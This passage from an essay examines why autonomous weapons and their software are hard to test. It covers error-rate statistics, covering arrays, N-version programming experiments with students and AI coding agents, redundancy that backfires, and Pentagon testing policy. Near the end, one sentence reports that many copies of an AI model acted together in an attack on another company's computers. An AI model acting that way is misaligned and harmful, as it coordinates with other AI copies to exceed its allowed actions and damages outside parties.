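Outsiders know about the F-35's unrecorded resets because the testing office reported them. In May 2025 the secretary of defence ordered that office to cut civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the auditors asked lawmakers, among other things, whether the office needs its own store of test data, since it now relies on one that a contractor manages. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon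 scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the public reports were ending too. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. The services may go on finding faults, but engineers working on similar weapons elsewhere will probably hear about fewer of them.

### When the fault is in learned software

The Patriot followed rules that programmers had written. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems often do well in predictable settings and poorly in new ones, because they can only follow those rules. Machine-learning software gets its behaviour from training examples, which amount to an unwritten specification. If the examples show vehicles only in summer, a recogniser may work well until it snows, even though nobody wrote down an assumption that it would not snow. A latent fault can therefore survive in learned software for the same reason as at Dhahran.

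The cause of an error is harder to find in a neural network than it was in the Patriot. GAO could trace the Patriot's error to individual machine instructions and calculate its size for any running time. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of values set during training, and usually no single value causes a mistake. Engineers can look for what the images that the network gets wrong have in common, but its errors need not grow steadily with snowfall as the Patriot's did with time. If the recogniser lost 20 per cent of its accuracy in light snow, engineers could not calculate from that figure how much snow would make it useless.

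Engineers also repair neural networks differently from ordinary software. The Patriot's programmers could correct the conversion of time and check the result by arithmetic. Engineers usually correct a network by retraining it with added examples, which can change how it responds to objects it already recognised correctly. Changes to ordinary software can also break working functions, as happened with the F-35, but a programmer can trace which parts of the code use which others. Retraining may also reduce a fault without removing it. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training networks on deliberately misleading inputs made them somewhat harder to fool, but that no complete solution was known.

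New software versions can now reach the field much faster. The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran after its release. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes forces updating weapons, including their AI models, in hours, days or weeks, and cites a Navy update to Aegis software at sea in 2024. Such speed would have helped at Dhahran because engineers had already understood and corrected the fault. It helps less when nobody has noticed the fault, and a retrained model sent out overnight may introduce a new one.

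Commanders can sometimes work around a fault in the neural network without repairing it, for instance by forbidding the weapon to attack in snow or outside a small area. Programmers would write those limits in ordinary code, which the weapon would also need for its clock, map coordinates and displays. A timing error in that code, like the one at Dhahran, could point a well-trained network at the wrong patch of ground.

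## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

If an autonomous weapon has a true error rate of *p*, the chance that it attacks no friendly or civilian objects in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate after *n* trials without an error. Three thousand error-free trials put the limit at one in a thousand. A limit of one in a million takes three million error-free trials, or nearly six years of continuous testing at one trial a minute. If the weapon makes one error during testing, it takes about 4.7 million trials in all to reach the same limit.

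Even an error rate of one in a million can lead to errors in use, because a weapon may encounter many objects that it should leave alone, as the Patriot batteries did in Iraq. If a fleet with that error rate encountered two million friendly or civilian objects, it would make two errors on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of an error in two million encounters, if the rate is at the limit |
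|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 86% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 18% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 2% |

The last column gives the worst case that is still plausible after the trials. A perfect weapon would produce the same clean record, so we cannot distinguish the two from the trials alone.

### Two papers from 1993

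Two papers published in 1993 explain why engineers can't solve this problem just by testing software more. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure if they ran ten copies around the clock, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

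Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how software improves as engineers find and correct faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

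In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns from testing a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would probably never appear on a single computer, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 machines.

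Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. If we count encounters instead of hours, three million clean trials give a 60 per cent chance that the next two million encounters will also be free of errors. The remaining 40 per cent chance of at least one error is a better estimate than the worst-case 86 per cent, but it is still a high risk.

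An observer usually has other evidence, such as how well the developer's earlier products worked, but it helps less than one might expect. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who began with no opinion and saw ten out of ten comparable projects succeed would be justified in giving the next only an 11 in 12 chance of success. In another of their examples, engineers test a system for a thousand hours and want to claim that it has an even chance of running for a million. To justify that claim after the test, they would essentially have to believe it before the test began.

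These results are discouraging partly because the targets were so strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy is also harder to make free of faults. Testing can establish moderate reliability. If a hundred copies each ran for 300 hours without failing, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 10,000 hours. Ashmore, writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for a program that receives one input a month in service but that testers can run ten times a second. It would need only about 16 days of testing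 to show that it met their target.

### Covering combinations instead of counting trials

Both papers mostly treat software as a closed box that receives inputs more or less at random. Testers who know which conditions might matter can choose better trials. But Scharre warns that a complex weapon has too many possible interactions, both among its parts and with its surroundings, for anyone to verify its behaviour in all of them. Suppose fifty conditions could each take two values, such as day or night, dust or clear air, and a working or jammed radio link. There would be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 35,000 years.

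Testers may not need to try every combination of conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, 97 per cent of the faults would have shown up if testers had tried every pair of settings, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. Some serious failures needed only one condition, as when the cruiser USS Yorktown lost its network because a program divided by a zero in a database field.

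If no failure depends on more than six conditions, testers only have to cover every setting of every group of six. Fifty two-way conditions form 1,225 pairs with four possible settings each, or 4,900 settings in all. They also form about 15.9 million groups of six with 64 settings each, or roughly a billion in all. But every test sets all fifty conditions at once, so it covers one setting of every pair and one of every group of six.

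A covering array is a list of tests chosen so that every setting of every group of a given size appears at least once. With three conditions there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Dust | Radio link | Friendly vehicles nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | working | no |
| 2 | no | jammed | yes |
| 3 | yes | working | yes |
| 4 | yes | jammed | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of settings. However, no test combines dust, jamming and friendly vehicles, so these tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

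The savings grow quickly with more conditions. A random test of fifty conditions has a one in 64 chance of containing any particular setting of six. After 1,317 random tests, the average number still missing from the roughly one billion possible settings is just below one, so at least one list of 1,317 tests must include them all. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes a program that generates such lists. The paper calls the method "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

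This is the best reason to think testing is not hopeless, and it weakens Perrow's argument that nobody could list all the dangerous combinations. A six-way covering array would have included all four failures at Three Mile Island together if testers had listed them. The number of combinations is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, but testers still have to think of the strange conditions. A specialist interviewed by Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, said the method works only if testers first identify the conditions and the values each can take.

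The Patriot failure at Dhahran required only two conditions, a long running time and a fast target. Testing every pair of conditions would have found the fault if "running for 100 hours" had been on the list of conditions to test. Adding it to a covering array would have required very few extra tests.

The evidence that failures need only a few conditions also has gaps. The reports for 233 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices were too vague for the researchers to count the conditions, and the most complicated failures may well be the hardest to describe. Later work by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cites studies in which testing every pair would have found from 50 to 97 per cent of faults. The 2004 paper also cautions that the method may suit real-time software less well, because its failures can depend on the order of events. Order and timing mattered at Three Mile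 Island, and they matter when weapons exchange tracks and fire within seconds. Testers must also divide continuous quantities, such as speed or brightness, into a few ranges and assume the software behaves the same way throughout each range.

### Why autonomous weapons are harder to test

That assumption is especially doubtful for learned perception. A bridge that carries twice its expected load will normally carry the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one stress. A neural network may recognise a truck in one picture and miss it in the next, although both count as "truck, dust, low sun", so one clean test of a setting proves little. To set an upper limit of one error in a thousand for each of 1,300 tests, testers would need to run every test 3,000 times, or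 about four million trials in total.

The error rate also depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a weapon mistakes one tractor in a thousand for a tank and makes no other errors. If one object in a thousand on the test range is a tractor, its error rate there is one in a million. In farming country, where one object in ten might be a tractor, the same weapon's error rate would be one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to convert a reliability figure from one to the other. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed.

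Updates invalidate some of the earlier test evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only apparent way to become confident that a correction hasn't introduced a new fault is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A developer who updated a weapon every week and wanted three million new trials of each version would have to complete about five a second. Most military AI stays fixed between updates, but Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, considers weapons that would keep learning in the field in her Homeland Security News Wire commentary, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A certificate describes a weapon under particular conditions at one time, so it would lose meaning as the weapon changed. Her examples from Ukraine in 2026 involve drones that apparently chose targets without a human link, but she says they were not adapting to battlefield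 data.

A group of weapons can also behave differently from any one of its members. If ten drones can each be searching, tracking, attacking or returning, the group has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states, not counting the drones' positions. A million single-drone flights without a failure would not show what happens when one drone passes a mistaken track to another. According to the explanation Ding cites, Patriot's ghost tracks arose only when radars operated close together. Testers would have to count each mission by the whole group as one trial, and would complete far fewer trials than if they tested drones individually.

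### Simulation, proof, limits and gradual fielding

Developers can run millions of trials in a simulator. If each encounter takes a second, one computer can complete three million in 35 days, and a thousand computers can do it in less than an hour. Butler and Finelli were concerned that checking a program's answer often takes longer than running the program, but a simulation already specifies which objects are civilian. The results are only as good as the simulator's resemblance to the world, so simulation has the same weakness as a covering array with an incomplete list. A simulator that leaves out interference between neighbouring radars will never produce a ghost track from it, however many trials it runs.

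With formal proof, engineers don't need to sample inputs. They write down exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every allowed input. They might prove, for example, that the software never releases a weapon when the recorded position lies outside a set boundary. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the proof itself may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If an enemy falsifies the position signal, the weapon can strike outside the boundary even though the proof is correct. Engineers cannot prove in the same way that the weapon will recognise a civilian vehicle, because nobody has an exact definition of what every civilian vehicle looks like.

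Limits on the weapon while it is running, such as a small area and a short time, are more useful because they reduce the number of encounters. If limits cut the encounters from two million to 20,000, a rate of one error per million encounters gives a 2 per cent chance of any mistake. Even if testers have shown only that the rate is below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials without an error, the chance is at most 18 per cent. These figures hold only if the equipment enforcing the limits works and the area contains no unusual concentration of confusing objects.

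Armed forces can also introduce a weapon gradually, perhaps by having it record what it would have attacked while people make the decisions. This gives evidence from real conditions, but only if somebody checks the recordings and the software stays much the same from one stage to the next. Each stage should also not involve too many more encounters than the weapon has already handled. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a weapon with a clean record only a 1 in 11 chance of making no errors over ten times as many further encounters, unless there are other grounds for trusting it.

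### What American rules require

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The new version requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. After a change to a weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work and must test any new operating state. Senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

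These rules cover many of the problems described above, including updates and limits on time and area. But because the directive sets no maximum failure rate, testers have no target number of trials. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), then an analyst on the Joint Staff, explains that any munition American services might use in joint operations also needs a joint safety review, and that the initial safety work should finish before full engineering development begins. He also acknowledged that operators were finding it increasingly hard to predict how autonomous weapons would perform against an adaptive enemy.

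The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text, which is separate from directive 3000.09, describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But if AI did start actions in practice, commanders would rely more on testing, since a person who only monitors has less time to catch a mistake.

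On 28 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of defences against drones, including weapons and passive sensors. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, accept relevant test results from other parts of the department, and issue temporary approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a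 corrected copy in November.

Sharing test results between two uses of a system makes sense when the uses are alike, because repeating the review wastes time while drones get through. But it can be hard to decide whether they are alike. A system tested over a desert base may meet very different aircraft near a city, and a retrained model may look like a minor update. Officials who wait for evidence of a new risk before testing for it may never find it.

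The department has been more cautious about code written with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety. Reviewers can still miss faults in this code, as they can in any code. The guidance also requires developers to record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. This record would help investigators trace a fault.

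In May 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts that left the Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. American law still requires the office to assess major programmes before full production, so smaller programmes, which include many drones, will probably lose the most scrutiny. The services still do most of the testing themselves, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services to question whether the tests were realistic.

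In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But a service that introduces a weapon gradually needs that monitoring to learn from the weapon's early use. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had hired three.

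## Backups and identical copies that fail together

Testers can seldom demonstrate very low error rates directly, so designers combine several moderately reliable parts and multiply their failure rates, as engineers did for the safety devices in nuclear weapons. Suppose two channels check each target, and each lets a mistake through once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million uses.

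Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel. The chance of a joint failure becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about one in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. A third channel exposed to the same causes would hardly change the result. To keep joint failures of two channels below two in a million, engineers would have to hold the shared causes to about one failure in every thousand.

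They would also have to show that the backups fail independently. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, experiments cannot establish this when failures are extremely rare. Measuring how often the backups fail together would take the millions of trials that multiplying their individual failure rates was supposed to avoid.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a form of backup for software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of that assumption.

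Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of use.

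The 27 versions of the program were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, a program could measure the angle between them, which would be 0 or 180 degrees if they did. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Working at different sites and having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. They occurred at both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

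Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three versions failed about 40 times per million tests on average, making them roughly 18 times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed about once per million tests, an improvement of more than 600 times over a single version.

### The dispute over the experiment

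Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, had helped propose N-version programming. He and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson's results reflected only their casual methods and their use of classroom programmers. In an experiment by Avizienis's group, six two-person teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different programming language. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

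Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their results. They argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, and a vote goes wrong whether the faults are identical or not. The Los Angeles group had published no failure rates for its experiment, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

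A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, later tested twenty programs and also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that backups work better for hardware because physical parts wear out at different times, whereas a design fault is present in every copy from the start.

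Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this exchange, since their critics disputed a statistical result without running the statistical test. But the critics were right that the experiment was small. The longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications, and they never claimed that voting was useless. Better working methods might have reduced the shared faults, although Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) argued from a formal model that minor changes in how teams develop software would make little difference.

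### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

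Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the matching programs came from different companies' tools and used different languages. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fitted inside a circle, programs with this mistake calculated the circle through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

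Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged only about 173 each. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake. Voting therefore offers hardly any protection against an error that most programmers, human or artificial, are likely to make, although it protects well against one unusually poor program.

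### Three ways for a backup to backfire

People can also be backups, and they react to one another in ways that machines do not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which also apply to weapons.

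An air-defence weapon might have three checks: a classifier that judges from radar data whether an aircraft is hostile, an IFF check that looks for a friendly reply, and a human supervisor who can veto the attack. Suppose the classifier mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for an enemy, the IFF check fails for one in 100, and the supervisor misses one such error in ten. If these failures are independent, the weapon will attack one friendly aircraft in 100,000.

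**Shared causes.** Sagan's first reason was that an extra component can introduce a fault that makes all the others fail. A new guard might be working for the terrorists. An extra engine protects an aircraft against losing power, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner's tail engine broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps and fluid. The B-52 over Thule could have caused a similar failure by crashing into the radar.

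*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates two mechanisms that such examples often mix together. One part's failure can bring down others, as in the DC-10, or several parts can fail from the same outside cause. Designers can prevent much of the first kind of damage with barriers and distance. Outside causes are harder to deal with because the parts may be connected only by the situation they are in.

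For the air-defence weapon, an outside cause might be battle damage to a returning friendly aircraft. The aircraft may have lost the electrical power for its IFF reply and may be flying an odd course that the classifier associates with attackers. If the supervisor's screen shows only the results of those two checks, the supervisor has no grounds for a veto. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 returns in this state and all three checks fail for it, the weapon will attack about one friendly aircraft in 1,000, a hundred times the rate the designers calculated.

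People may slacken their efforts when they think someone else is also watching. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses Sagan's example of two American F-15 pilots who shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently, but he couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

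*Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people monitored an automated system alone or in teams. Team members who did not expect feedback on their own performance checked the system less often and found 25 per cent fewer of its failures than people who worked alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When team members expected individual feedback, they worked as carefully as people on their own, and teams did better than people working alone.

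A supervisor who knows that the classifier and the IFF equipment have already checked an aircraft may relax, much as the Patriot operators trusted their software. If the supervisor misses half of the errors instead of a tenth, the weapon will attack five times as many friendly aircraft. Technicians may also put off repairing an unreliable IFF set because the weapon has two other checks. A second supervisor may help very little unless the army also records what each of them catches.

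Sagan's last reason was that people who feel better protected may take more risks. A new check might cut the weapon's error rate by 90 percent. If the commander then allows the weapon to operate among ten times as many friendly aircraft, it will make as many mistaken attacks as before. This can be reasonable, since the commander gains wider protection against the enemy. But it is a serious mistake if the commander relies on the calculated error rate of one in 100,000 and the true rate is one in 1,000.

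In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument as applied to a guard force. Only shared causes, in this case infiltrators among the new guards, made security worse as the force grew. Slackening by itself wasted guards, and it also made infiltration more serious. Greater risk-taking did not reduce security by itself, but it used up the safety margin and left the facilities vulnerable to the other problems. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan also found that the harm from adding guards depended on whether managers' ability to supervise them kept pace. The simulation assumed values for all these effects, so it is better evidence of how they combine than of how strong they are.

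### How strong are these effects?

Whether Sagan's warning should change anyone's plans depends on the size of the effects. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's own illustration depended on one assumption. Sagan supposed that a single guard would be 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard would lower every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six would be useless. Bunn instead reduced each guard's effectiveness by a constant proportion with each addition. The table shows the results for both versions, assuming that the force succeeds if any one guard does.

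| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the proportional versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently do not believe that individual effort falls to zero. He also gives reasons why each guard might become more effective in a larger force. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, but they are more likely to stay if they have enough colleagues to win. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone, so one infiltrator can do less harm.

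Nobody has published figures showing how much less carefully a weapon's supervisor checks a target that a classifier has already approved. Bunn addressed the same uncertainty about guards by proposing to gather data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. An army could occasionally insert simulated friendly aircraft into a supervisor's display and count how many the supervisor lets the weapon attack. Bunn adds that people behave differently when they know they are in an exercise, so the army would learn most from tests the supervisor did not expect.

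### Conditions in which backups work

Backups work best when they are independent, like the satellites and radars that showed the warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. In the air-defence weapon, a camera that shows the supervisor the aircraft would be more useful than a second radar classifier, even if the camera were less accurate. It could reveal a friendly aircraft with battle damage, which a second classifier trained on similar data would probably also misclassify as hostile.

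Designers also need a safe response when the checks disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two early examples. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could still land by other means. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the signals red. Two programs are enough here because nobody needs to know which is right.

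A weapon that holds its fire when its checks disagree may let a real missile through, so the always/never dilemma also affects how designers connect the backups. Suppose three sensors each report a false target once in 1,000 uses. The extra sensors reduce mistaken attacks if all three must agree before the weapon fires, but they raise the rate to about three in 1,000 if any one of them can trigger an attack.

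The software experiments support Perrow's distrust of backups, because programs written by separate teams did not fail independently. But voting on their outputs made even the student programs much safer, so high-reliability theorists have good reason to rely on redundancy if the organisation keeps looking for shared causes of failure and measures each check separately.

### A thousand copies

A fleet of identical weapons raises the problem of shared causes on a larger scale. For example, each weapon in a fleet of 1,000 might have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing during an operation. In a second fleet of the same size, the weapons might instead share a single fault, with a one-in-1,000 chance that the operation will trigger it in all of them.

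| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A commander who knew only the average could not tell these fleets apart. The operating record would be misleading, because the fleet with the shared fault would usually look better. It would typically complete hundreds of operations without a failure, while the other fleet would lose a weapon in most of its operations.

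In February 2007, a group of F-22 fighters was flying from Hawaii to Japan when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation and some other functions, could not restore them by restarting the computers, and followed their tanker aircraft safely back to Hawaii. Accounts put the number of fighters between six and twelve. Having several aircraft gave the group no protection, because they all had the same software and crossed the line on the same flight.

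A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only if the conditions that trigger it occur in all the weapons at about the same time. The Patriot's 1991 clock error grew the longer a battery ran, so restarting the batteries at different times would have kept them from all losing their targets together. A fault triggered by a particular date is more dangerous to a fleet because every clock reaches that date at once. A fault that spreads through messages is also more dangerous if one weapon's mistaken report can trigger the same error in the next.

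Identical copies also have an advantage, because a large fleet reveals rare faults sooner and engineers can then correct every weapon with a single update. This works well when the first failure affects one weapon away from combat, but it is of little use if the first failure affects the whole fleet during a battle.

### How much damage a fleet could do

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do between starting to fail and being stopped by a person. The aggregate damage potential is the total for all weapons with the same fault. Suppose a drone carries four missiles and can attack once every five minutes, and its operators need fifteen minutes to notice a fault and shut the drone down. One faulty drone can make three mistaken attacks. A thousand drones with the same fault can make 3,000 if they all encounter objects to attack. In the worst case, which Scharre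 calls "mass fratricide", large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

Two measures could also lower the maximum number of attacks without a better classifier. If the operators could stop the drones within five minutes, the maximum would fall to 1,000. Launching only a hundred drones at a time would reduce it by nine-tenths, provided somebody examined the first group's results before launching the next. Both measures would reduce the fleet's speed or its ability to attack all at once.

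The variation in human error that Scharre values makes it less likely that a whole force will make the same mistake. One tired gunner may fire at a friendly vehicle while the next recognises it. But common orders, training and displays make people more alike, so their errors are less independent than this suggests. Several members of the Vincennes crew mistakenly thought the airliner was descending, and Patriot operators shared the same training and trusted the same software. Even Knight and Leveson's programmers, who worked alone and up to 3,000 miles apart, wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs.

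People take time to spread an error, and some may object to what they see. Copies of a program respond to the same input in much the same way and can exchange messages very quickly. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that many copies of an AI model had acted together in an attack on another company's computers that July.

### Whether different models fail differently

An armed force could try to avoid mass failures by buying weapons from several suppliers. This would help to the extent that the suppliers' target-recognition software makes different mistakes. But suppliers often use similar network designs and training pictures. If every supplier's training set includes few pictures of tractors, several networks may confuse tractors with tanks, even though different engineers trained them.

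Researchers have found that a picture altered to fool one image-recognition network often fools others too, including some with a different design. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this weakness was common across the neural networks then in wide use. The AI-written launch programs of 2026 are newer evidence that errors can coincide across suppliers. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools failed on exactly the same inputs. Those programs solved a geometry problem rather than recognising targets, so the proportion may be quite different for weapons. But a buyer should test both products on the same difficult cases before assuming that a second supplier provides an independent check.

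### What a mixed fleet costs

Suppose an armed force replaces its 1,000 identical weapons with 500 of each of two types, and each type has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a mass failure. The average number of failed weapons remains one. The chance that the whole fleet fails drops from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but the chance that at least half of it fails roughly doubles, to two in 1,000.

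Using two types of weapon helps most when the main worry is losing the ability to fight, because if one type stops working, the other can continue. It helps less against mistaken attacks, because either type can make them, and 500 weapons attacking the wrong side would already be a disaster. To reduce mistaken attacks, the two types would have to check each other before firing. That requires a communications link, takes time and gives each type a new way to affect the other.

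A mixed fleet is also more expensive to maintain, because each type needs its own spare parts, training and updates. If testers divided three million error-free trials equally between two types, they could show only that each has an error rate below one in 500,000, instead of one in a million for a single type. They would also need to test the types together. Five types can interact in ten pairs, and ten types in 45, so a force that mixes types to avoid shared faults may have more of the unexpected interactions that Perrow described.

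Shape of Code notes that *N* versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one, and that AI has now made writing them much cheaper. It has not removed the cost of testing and maintaining them. In their reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson complained that almost no study had compared writing separate versions with spending the same money on better testing or formal proof. The 2026 experiment suggests why that comparison matters. More than half of its programs had no failures in a million tests, so a buyer who tested them all and kept one of the best would have done better than one who used an average group of three.

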